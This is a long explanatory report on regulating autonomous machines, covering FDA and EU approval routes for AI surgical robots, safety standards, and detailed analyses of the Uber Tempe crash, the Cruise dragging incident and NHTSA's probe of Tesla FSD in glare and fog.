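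A manufacturer would have trouble finding a predicate for a robot that operates on soft tissue by itself. FDA's *TPLC*, a page on TruDi's device type, limits the type to procedures with a rigid anatomical structure, such as a skull but not a gallbladder, that the system can match to a scan or to digitised landmarks. Ordinary surgical robots work on soft tissue under the surgeon's direct control, and replacing that control with a learned policy such as SRT-H would very likely raise different questions of safety. Some robots with more autonomy can still use the 510(k) route. The TSolution One, for example, mills bone by itself, but it follows a plan that people can check before the cut.

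For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the manufacturer can request De Novo classification. It must show that the benefits outweigh the risks and that suitable controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. These can include special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device, such as a performance test or a warning on the label. Other manufacturers can later use the device as a predicate, but their devices must meet the same special controls.

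*FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) reports that the FDA granted the TESSA system De Novo classification in July 2026. TESSA builds a 3D model of a joint from MRI or CT images and overlays it on live video during keyhole surgery. It guides the surgeon but does not move the instruments. For a robot that moves them itself, the FDA could use special controls to require tests on living tissue, an independent stop function or a limit on which patients qualify.

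Premarket approval is for the highest-risk class of devices. The manufacturer has to show that its own device is safe and effective, normally with evidence that includes clinical trials, and cannot rely on similarity to a predicate device. A robot that decides where to cut near major blood vessels may well need premarket approval if the FDA concludes that special controls are not enough. The FDA would also have to approve the first trials in people, because the robot could seriously injure them.

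### Clinical evidence and recalls

It is hard to establish whether clinical studies would prevent recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within 15 months of authorisation.

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
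|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| Study information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, devices with missing information had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. The effect of hardware is much clearer. Devices that combine software with hardware, as surgical robots do, had 4.45 times the hazard of software alone, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66. This is to be expected, since they have more parts that can go wrong.

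Recalls also depend on how closely people look for problems. Reuters reports that an FDA unit of AI specialists, who tried to make devices' models fail before authorisation, lost about 15 of its 40 members in early 2025. Two former employees said that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A government spokesman replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and continues to recruit. Even with rigorous standards, reviewers who are short of time may not discover that a test set contains only easy cases.

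### Updating a model after authorisation

If a surgical robot learns from surgeons' corrections, as proposed for the suturing policy, each round of training produces a somewhat different device. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application each time. TruDi's third version has no such plan.

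The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, including the scores the model has to reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks. The device has to keep its intended use, so a plan for a gallbladder robot could cover retraining on more gallbladders but not a new operation on the liver.

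The choice of test matters a great deal. Suppose a model outlines anatomy in 950 ordinary scans and 50 unusual ones:

| Version | Errors in ordinary scans | Errors in unusual scans | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 of 950 | 5 of 50 | 6.5% |
| New | 30 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 5.0% |

The new version has a better overall score, but its error rate on unusual scans has risen from 10% to 40%. A plan that requires only a better average would let the manufacturer release it. The plan should therefore set a minimum score for each important group of patients. The test scans must also stay out of the training data.

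The law also prevents updates from gradually lowering the standard for other manufacturers. If a competitor names the device as a predicate, the FDA compares the new product with the version it reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

### Standards for risk, movement and software

Manufacturers usually support an application with international standards. Five are directly relevant to surgical robots, but none sets a minimum level of performance on unfamiliar anatomy.

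| Standard and edition | Subject | Relevance to noisy or unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (2019) | Risk management | Manufacturer identifies foreseeable hazards and sets its own limits for acceptable risk |
| IEC 60601-1 (2005, amended 2012 and 2020) | Electrical medical equipment | Equipment must stay safe when a single part fails |
| IEC 80601-2-77 (2019, amended 2023) | Robotic surgical equipment | Adds requirements for hazards such as unintended movement |
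| IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017) | Degree of autonomy | Guidance on dividing tasks between person and machine |
| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | Software development and maintenance | Prescribes a process but no accuracy for learned models |

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose that 10% of patients having gallbladder surgery by robot have abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crosses the bile duct, that surgeons miss one in 20 of these cases before the operation, and that the robot cuts the wrong tube in half of those missed cases. The probability of a wrong cut is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or one in 400 operations.

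The 10% matches the share of pig organs that the SRT-H researchers excluded, but the other two numbers are invented, and a manufacturer would have trouble finding real ones. When nobody can estimate a probability, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate and control the risk. For a severed bile duct, that should lead to strong protection, such as having the surgeon confirm every cut, but the manufacturer can only do this analysis if it has thought of the crossing artery.

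IEC 60601-1 deals well with a sensor that fails outright. If a robot's camera cable breaks, for example, that is a single fault, and the manufacturer must show that the robot remains safe. But when a neural network misreads an unusual organ in a sharp image, no part has failed. Engineers can treat the network's error as a fault and add an independent check, but the standard was not written for such errors.

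The software standard, IEC 62304, has a similar limitation. It classifies software by the harm a failure could cause and requires the most thorough documentation and testing where someone could die or be seriously injured. This helps prevent mistakes such as the wrong curette position. But a neural network can behave dangerously even when its code is flawless, because its behaviour depends on the training data.

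IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements, divides a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. TruDi monitors the instrument and proposes a path, while the surgeon chooses and acts. SRT-H does all four during its part of the operation, under a surgeon's supervision. Dividing the task this way shows where a person could still notice unusual anatomy.

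### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The regulation requires a clinical evaluation of every device, so its written requirements are stricter than those of the 510(k) route. But the manufacturer can sometimes use data from an equivalent device or justify relying on bench tests alone.

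The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of the device, or is the device itself, and a notified body has to assess the device. This covers most AI in surgical robots. The Act comes closer than the older device rules to naming the problems of noisy, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs:

- The training and test data must be sufficiently representative and reflect the setting in which people will use the system.
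- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings.
- It must have protection against inputs that someone has altered to make the model err, where this is relevant.
- A person must be able to oversee the system and stop it safely.

The Act does not specify how representative the data must be or how many errors are acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and delays in writing them were a main reason for postponing the duties.

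The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a manufacturer can sell a surgical robot in the EU without meeting the Act's requirements for resilience, although the Medical Device Regulation still requires the robot to be safe. The requirements could change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through the device rules.

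### Gradual autonomy and unfamiliar anatomy

The robots on the market are still much less autonomous than SRT-H. Lee and colleagues placed most of them at level 1 and none above level 3. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026) places most commercial systems at level 0, probably because it numbers the levels differently.

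This slow progress supports the view that the existing rules are sufficient. A manufacturer can automate the camera, then a single stitch, then a sequence of stitches, and collect evidence at each stage while a surgeon supervises. ISO 14971 already requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable anatomy, and the FDA can demand clinical trials or special controls when a change is too large for a 510(k). A separate approval system for autonomous robots would have to set requirements for machines that hardly anyone has used on patients.

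Critics doubt that the FDA's traditional approach will catch new kinds of failure. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that it "is not up to the task" for AI devices. Mir, Nishwa and Lee (2026), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, reviewed 17 studies of medical robots and found that researchers had mainly tested the robots' perception under controlled conditions. They add that regulators did not design existing frameworks for autonomous systems that keep adapting.

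Small changes between versions can also add up to a large one. In simulated operations, TruDi's average error was 1.1 mm in the second version and 1.2 mm in the third. That difference is too small to matter, but ten such increases would bring the error from 1.1 mm to 2.1 mm, even though each version was almost equivalent to the last. The fixed specification of 2 mm prevents this. Learned policies have no comparable specification for unusual patients, so a manufacturer could pass every comparison with the previous version without anyone measuring what the robot does when two tubes cross.

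The critics are right that a test is missing, but adding one does not require a new approval system. Surgeons could assemble cases with crossed vessels, scarring or metal implants, and an independent laboratory could keep them secret so that nobody trains a robot on them. The robot would pass a case if it acted correctly or stopped and called the surgeon in time. By the formula used for SRT-H, 59 passes without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 5% on such cases. The test would also need ordinary cases, because otherwise a robot that always called the surgeon would get a perfect score.

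Such a test would still miss anatomy that nobody thought to include, so hospitals would have to record new failures and add them to the collection. The FDA could make the test a special control when it grants De Novo classification to the first robot of this type. Any manufacturer that later used that robot as a predicate would then have to show that its own robot passes the test.

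## The Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

The reports about TruDi seldom establish what the device displayed at the moment of an injury, but for two crashes of self-driving cars, investigators have published what the software recorded, to within a fraction of a second. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on and dragged her six metres. Investigators found no failed sensor in either case.

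### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's car was a Volvo XC90 with added radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It was driving itself at night on a dry, lit road, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

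| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle (by radar) | No path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object (by lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
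| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | – | Employee turns the steering wheel |

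The car was about 107 metres away when its radar first detected Herzberg, and it hit her at 63 km/h (39 mph). It had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

### A new label erased the old positions

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of following that lane. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using the earlier positions whenever the classification changed. After each change, it had no history of Herzberg's movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the new label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, although she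 was walking across it. An unknown object had no goal and counted as stationary. The software treated it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

The sensor data gave good evidence of where she was going. A person crossing a road on foot moves about 1.4 metres sideways every second, and a line through her successive positions would have pointed towards the car's lane whether the software labelled her "vehicle", "bicycle" or "unknown". The software's uncertainty about what the object was should have made the car more cautious, but it repeatedly led to the prediction that nothing would enter the car's lane.

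Each of these rules is understandable on its own. Most vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes, and a car that predicted every unknown object would move into its path would keep stopping for rubbish at the roadside. The NTSB gives no reason for discarding earlier positions, but a plausible one is that a changed label may mean the software has confused two objects, in which case joining their positions would create a false path.

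The software's treatment of people who cross away from a crosswalk is harder to defend. It could not assign anyone the goal of crossing there, so it could predict such a crossing only from the person's measured speed, and only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, their operators regularly met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained the operators for it. The car hit Herzberg well within its operational design domain, on a mapped road, in permitted weather and at a permitted speed, but in a situation that the software could not handle.

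### One second without braking

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk (the rate at which braking increases) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.

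Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. This concern was reasonable because sudden stops make rear-end collisions more likely. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many of those followed needless braking.

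After the second had passed, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, as when it had recognized the hazard too late, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that removing the one-second delay would have achieved little without also allowing the brakes to act faster. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. With jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted 7 metres per second squared. Even if braking had started immediately, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 56 km/h instead of 63. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed, and with that limit the impact speed would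 have been about 37 km/h.

An earlier correct prediction would have helped much more. Under the original limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres from Herzberg when the lidar first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted then that she would continue across the road, the car could have stopped without emergency braking. Both calculations leave out the small delay before the brakes respond.

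The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reached a similar conclusion using a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

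### The safety driver and Uber's safety management

With automatic braking restricted, the car depended on the operator. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. In a police test at the same time of night, an officer in the car could see a person with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

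The software did not alert the operator until a second after it began to suppress braking. Impact was then 0.2 seconds away, which left too little time for any human to respond.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. But the investigators found that such inattention is a typical effect of automation. People are poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the system improves. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode.

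Uber's management had made the problem worse. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one, because a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events and the company wanted to run more cars. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 their checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rules. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no manager who worked solely on the risks of road testing.

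For a safety case, these failures matter as much as the operator's phone use. Uber had justified weak automatic braking by relying on a human to intervene, so it needed evidence that the human would be watching, but its own records suggested that the human would not be.

### What changed after Tempe

Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when it relabeled the object, and it could predict that pedestrians would cross mid-block. It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked to make unavoidable crashes less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, two people rode in each car, and a chime sounded if a camera detected that the person in the driver's seat had looked away for several seconds.

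In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact, and the car avoided Herzberg. The company also reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. But its cars were driving only a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph (40 km/h) at the time, so this is weak evidence about false alarms on faster and more varied roads.

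The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks and checking that the precautions against them work. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require safety reports, which were then voluntary, from every company that tests self-driving cars and to assess whether the safeguards are adequate. It also asked Arizona to have experts review applications before allowing tests.

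Uber later sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the recommendation about the safety management system was not closed until April 2024, more than six years after Herzberg's death.

### The crash in San Francisco

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published two reviews it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent wrote a partly redacted technical analysis. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reviews' timelines and drew safety lessons that neither had covered. The Cruise car, which had nobody inside, and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. Both were crossing the junction when a pedestrian walked in front of them against her signal.

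| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk; Cruise car is moving at 9 km/h |
| −4.7 | Having crossed the Cruise car's lane, she stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 35 km/h; Cruise car is moving at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | Cruise car starts braking and steering, at 31 km/h |
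| 0 | Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again, dragging her underneath |
| 5.8 | Disagreement between the wheel sensors triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

The Cruise car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane, to avoid her completely. Exponent put a typical human reaction time at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds even for an expected hazard, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

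Koopman argues that the danger was visible much earlier. The software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's own. A camera then recorded the Nissan hitting her. At that moment, the Cruise car still had about two seconds left to start braking in time to stop. Exponent still wrote that even a reaction to the Nissan's collision might not have prevented the second one, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 0.78 seconds.

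Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. The software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. He thinks the acceleration may have broken California's traffic rules, although the rule he cites allows a driver to slow down "or take any other action" needed to protect a pedestrian. Speeding up also left less time to deal with what happened next.

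In one respect, Cruise's software handled uncertainty better than Uber's. It recognised the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, but it braked without waiting for a stable label because something was in the road and might be a vulnerable person. The software made its most serious mistake after the Cruise car hit her.

### A fallback based on the wrong collision

After a collision, Cruise's software selected a response based on the type of impact. It could make an emergency stop and stay where it was, or pull over to the outermost lane. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which its designers considered safer than stopping in traffic.

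The software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that its body partly blocked the lidar's view of her. The software was tracking her in the wrong position, and after the impact it had no correct record that she was under the car. It therefore selected the pull-over.

Even that mistake should not have made the car move, because the car was already in the outermost lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of this lane, so the software did not treat the car's position as a suitable place to stop. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

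The pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to the left-hand camera. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. About two seconds into the manoeuvre, one wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. A monitor detected the abnormal difference in wheel speeds, though not its cause, and eventually put the car into a degraded state, which slowed it to a stop. According to Koopman, the car could otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

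Pulling over is often a sensible fallback because robotaxis that stop in place can cause trouble, as they did in Wuhan. San Francisco had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing roads and emergency crews. But moving the car relies on the same sensors, map and software whose errors may have caused the emergency, so it is safe only if the car has good evidence that the space around and beneath it is clear.

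The response should also depend on how bad each mistake would be, not only on which type of collision is most likely. Even if the software had put the probability of a side impact at 95%, a 5% chance that a person was under the car would have been a good reason to stay put, because waiting would probably only have blocked a lane for a short time, while moving could kill someone.

Koopman recommends that a car in this situation get at least a remote operator's approval before moving again. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have caused only a short delay. Remote staff can become overloaded when a whole fleet needs help, as in the San Francisco power cut, but serious collisions are rare enough for an operator to examine each one. If no operator can connect, the car should stay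 stopped until someone arrives.

### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed government officials the day after the crash. In several of those meetings, Cruise's representatives tried to show a full video but did not mention the dragging. A poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing the dragging in the video. Cruise did not tell the press about it either. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that employees had intended to mislead regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude.

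The law firm, whose clients included Cruise and GM, had interviewed only Cruise's side. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. The report's conclusion about intent is therefore weaker evidence than the speeds and times the car recorded.

The dragging of the pedestrian revealed a fault in Cruise's post-crash software that could cause the same mistake in its other cars, which were still carrying passengers. Regulators who knew only about the first impact could reasonably blame the Nissan driver for the crash. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

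In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24% of its employees. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and turned to driver assistance for privately owned cars.

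## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Uber's radar detected Elaine Herzberg almost six seconds before the car hit her, so the car had the information it needed, but its software misused it. In a group of Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, the cameras themselves seem to have lost their view of the road. The cars were using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes. As FSD is a level 2 system, the person in the driver's seat is still the driver and has to watch the road. FSD relies on cameras alone, and sun glare, fog and dust can degrade their images.

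### From four crashes to 3.2 million cars

On 28 November 2023, a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into this crash and three others involving Model 3 cars and one alleged injury, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and estimates that 3,203,754 cars have the system. It also lists six recent incidents that may be related.

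An engineering analysis could provide the basis for a recall, but it does not establish that a product is defective, Transport Topics notes. An earlier analysis led to a recall of Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system. Tesla filed that recall in December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, for all models with any version of Autopilot, according to the agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

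NHTSA has narrowed the alleged defect since 2024, when its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* described FSD as failing to "fully detect or respond appropriately to" reduced visibility. The allegation is now that the car fails to detect that its vision is degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. This is easier to test, but Tesla could address it with earlier warnings alone, even if the car kept driving too fast for what its cameras could see.

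### A monitor that depends on the cameras it checks

Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. For the camera-only setup, it developed a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. Cameras can fail to detect the road even when every part is working, so the problem falls under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

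In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-question letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks about two components of the detector, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It asks how many images of fog, glare and dust their training data contained, and which confidence value triggers an alert. These questions suggest that a trained network scores the camera images and that the car issues a warning when the score crosses a threshold.

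In the letter, NHTSA also says it wants Tesla to measure the time between successive events: fog or glare comes into view, the system recognises it, the system decides whether to keep driving, the driver receives an alert, and FSD switches off.

Poor camera visibility is hard to detect because the detector has only the cameras' own images to work from. A smooth grey patch could be fog, an overcast sky or the back of a plain lorry. If fog hides a car completely, the image may look the same as one of an empty road in fog, so the detector can recognise the fog but cannot determine whether it is hiding anything.

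Tesla has to trade missed detections against false alarms, as with the suturing robot's detector. NHTSA asks which updates since April 2023 were meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to make a frequent alert less annoying. But without the chime, a driver looking out of the side window won't notice the alert. If it came too often, keeping the chime for serious cases would have been safer than removing it entirely.

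### Warnings that came too late

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

This is good evidence that the detector can fail in ordinary weather, but it does not show how often. Suppose FSD drives into 10,000 dangerous stretches of fog or glare and the detector gives a timely warning in 99% of them. If drivers who receive the warning never crash, and one in ten of the others crashes, there will be ten crashes. An investigator who looked only at those crashes would find that the detector had failed every time. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla for the numbers of correct warnings, missed detections and false alarms.

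Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier alert would have helped only if the driver had reacted in time. NHTSA's concern covers the updated detector as well as the original, and in March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

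Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes, according to NHTSA's summary of the first phase of the investigation. Working from the sensor's raw light measurements could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. It cannot recover detail where light has already pushed a pixel to its maximum, and it does little against fog, which scatters light before it reaches the lens. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for test results and a list of the cars that use the method.

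### How fast a car can go when it sees 40 metres

A driver or a machine should be able to stop within the distance it can see. If v is the speed in metres per second, t the reaction time, a the braking deceleration and D the sight distance, then

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ D.

The first term is the distance the car covers before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. With braking at 6 metres per second squared and a sight distance of 40 metres, the condition becomes v·t + v²/12 ≤ 40, and the highest permitted speed is

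v = −6t + √(36t² + 480).

A system that reacts in 0.5 seconds may drive at up to 19.1 m/s (about 69 km/h). If the car depends on a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to notice the danger and brake, the limit falls to 11.6 m/s (about 42 km/h). The last column of the next table adds one second for a monitor that has to alert the driver first.

| Sight distance | System reacts in 0.5 s | Driver reacts in 2.5 s | Alert after 1 s, driver 2.5 s later |
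|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 24 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 42 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 82 km/h | 70 km/h |

The higher speeds are safe only if the system detects an obstacle as soon as it comes within the sight distance. If FSD drives at 69 km/h and fails to detect a stopped car 40 metres ahead, a driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds cannot prevent the collision, because the car travels 48 metres before the driver brakes.

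The warning therefore has to come before there is anything to brake for. Slowing from 100 to 42 km/h at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared takes about eight seconds and 160 metres. An alert immediately before a crash leaves no time for that or for the driver to take over. A detector that recognises fog as it thickens could allow both, with the car slowing down by itself while the driver takes over.

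A driver can help more in glare than in fog. With the sun visor down or sunglasses on, the driver may see a pedestrian whom the camera has lost. Fog limits the driver's eyes about as much as the camera, so handing over control does not make it safe to keep the speed the car had before the fog.

In November 2026, Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD to selected customers. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims that the new version handles speed better in bad weather and improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. The 25-fold figure is not specific to fog or glare. Tesla also says that the car will monitor the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles. If drivers become less attentive as a result, t grows and the maximum speed at which they can still rescue the car falls.

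### What drivers believe the system can do

The calculation assumes a driver who is ready to take over. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. At level 2, the driver has to decide whether the fog is too thick for FSD, often with little idea of how well the cameras work in it.

Tesla's publicity has not made that decision easier. The July letter quotes 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla wrote in one that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight that it "can operate in all conditions". When a driver asked whether he could text while using a new version, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A footnote on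 Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, but a driver who has read the posts and missed the footnote has little reason to switch FSD off in fog.

### What the investigation has not established

NHTSA still called the defect "alleged" in its July letter. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far these cars drove with FSD in glare or fog. People also crash in such conditions, so to show that FSD is more dangerous or safer than an unassisted driver, investigators would need crashes per kilometre for both in similar visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather.

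The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) notes that numerous Tesla crash reports arrived several months or more after the crashes. Late reports delay the search for patterns while other cars keep driving with the same software.

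It is also unknown whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the first phase of the investigation, and in its July letter NHTSA requests the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it. Electrek (2026) writes that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss, but says it does not know the contents. NHTSA describes the document as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. That makes Electrek's guess plausible, but what Tesla measured can't be determined from the title and NHTSA's interest.

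Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. These answers are the most likely to settle the open questions.

### Why Tesla gave up radar

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from the Model 3 and Model Y. Musk has defended the camera-only approach by arguing that radar adds more noise than useful signal and that people drive by sight.

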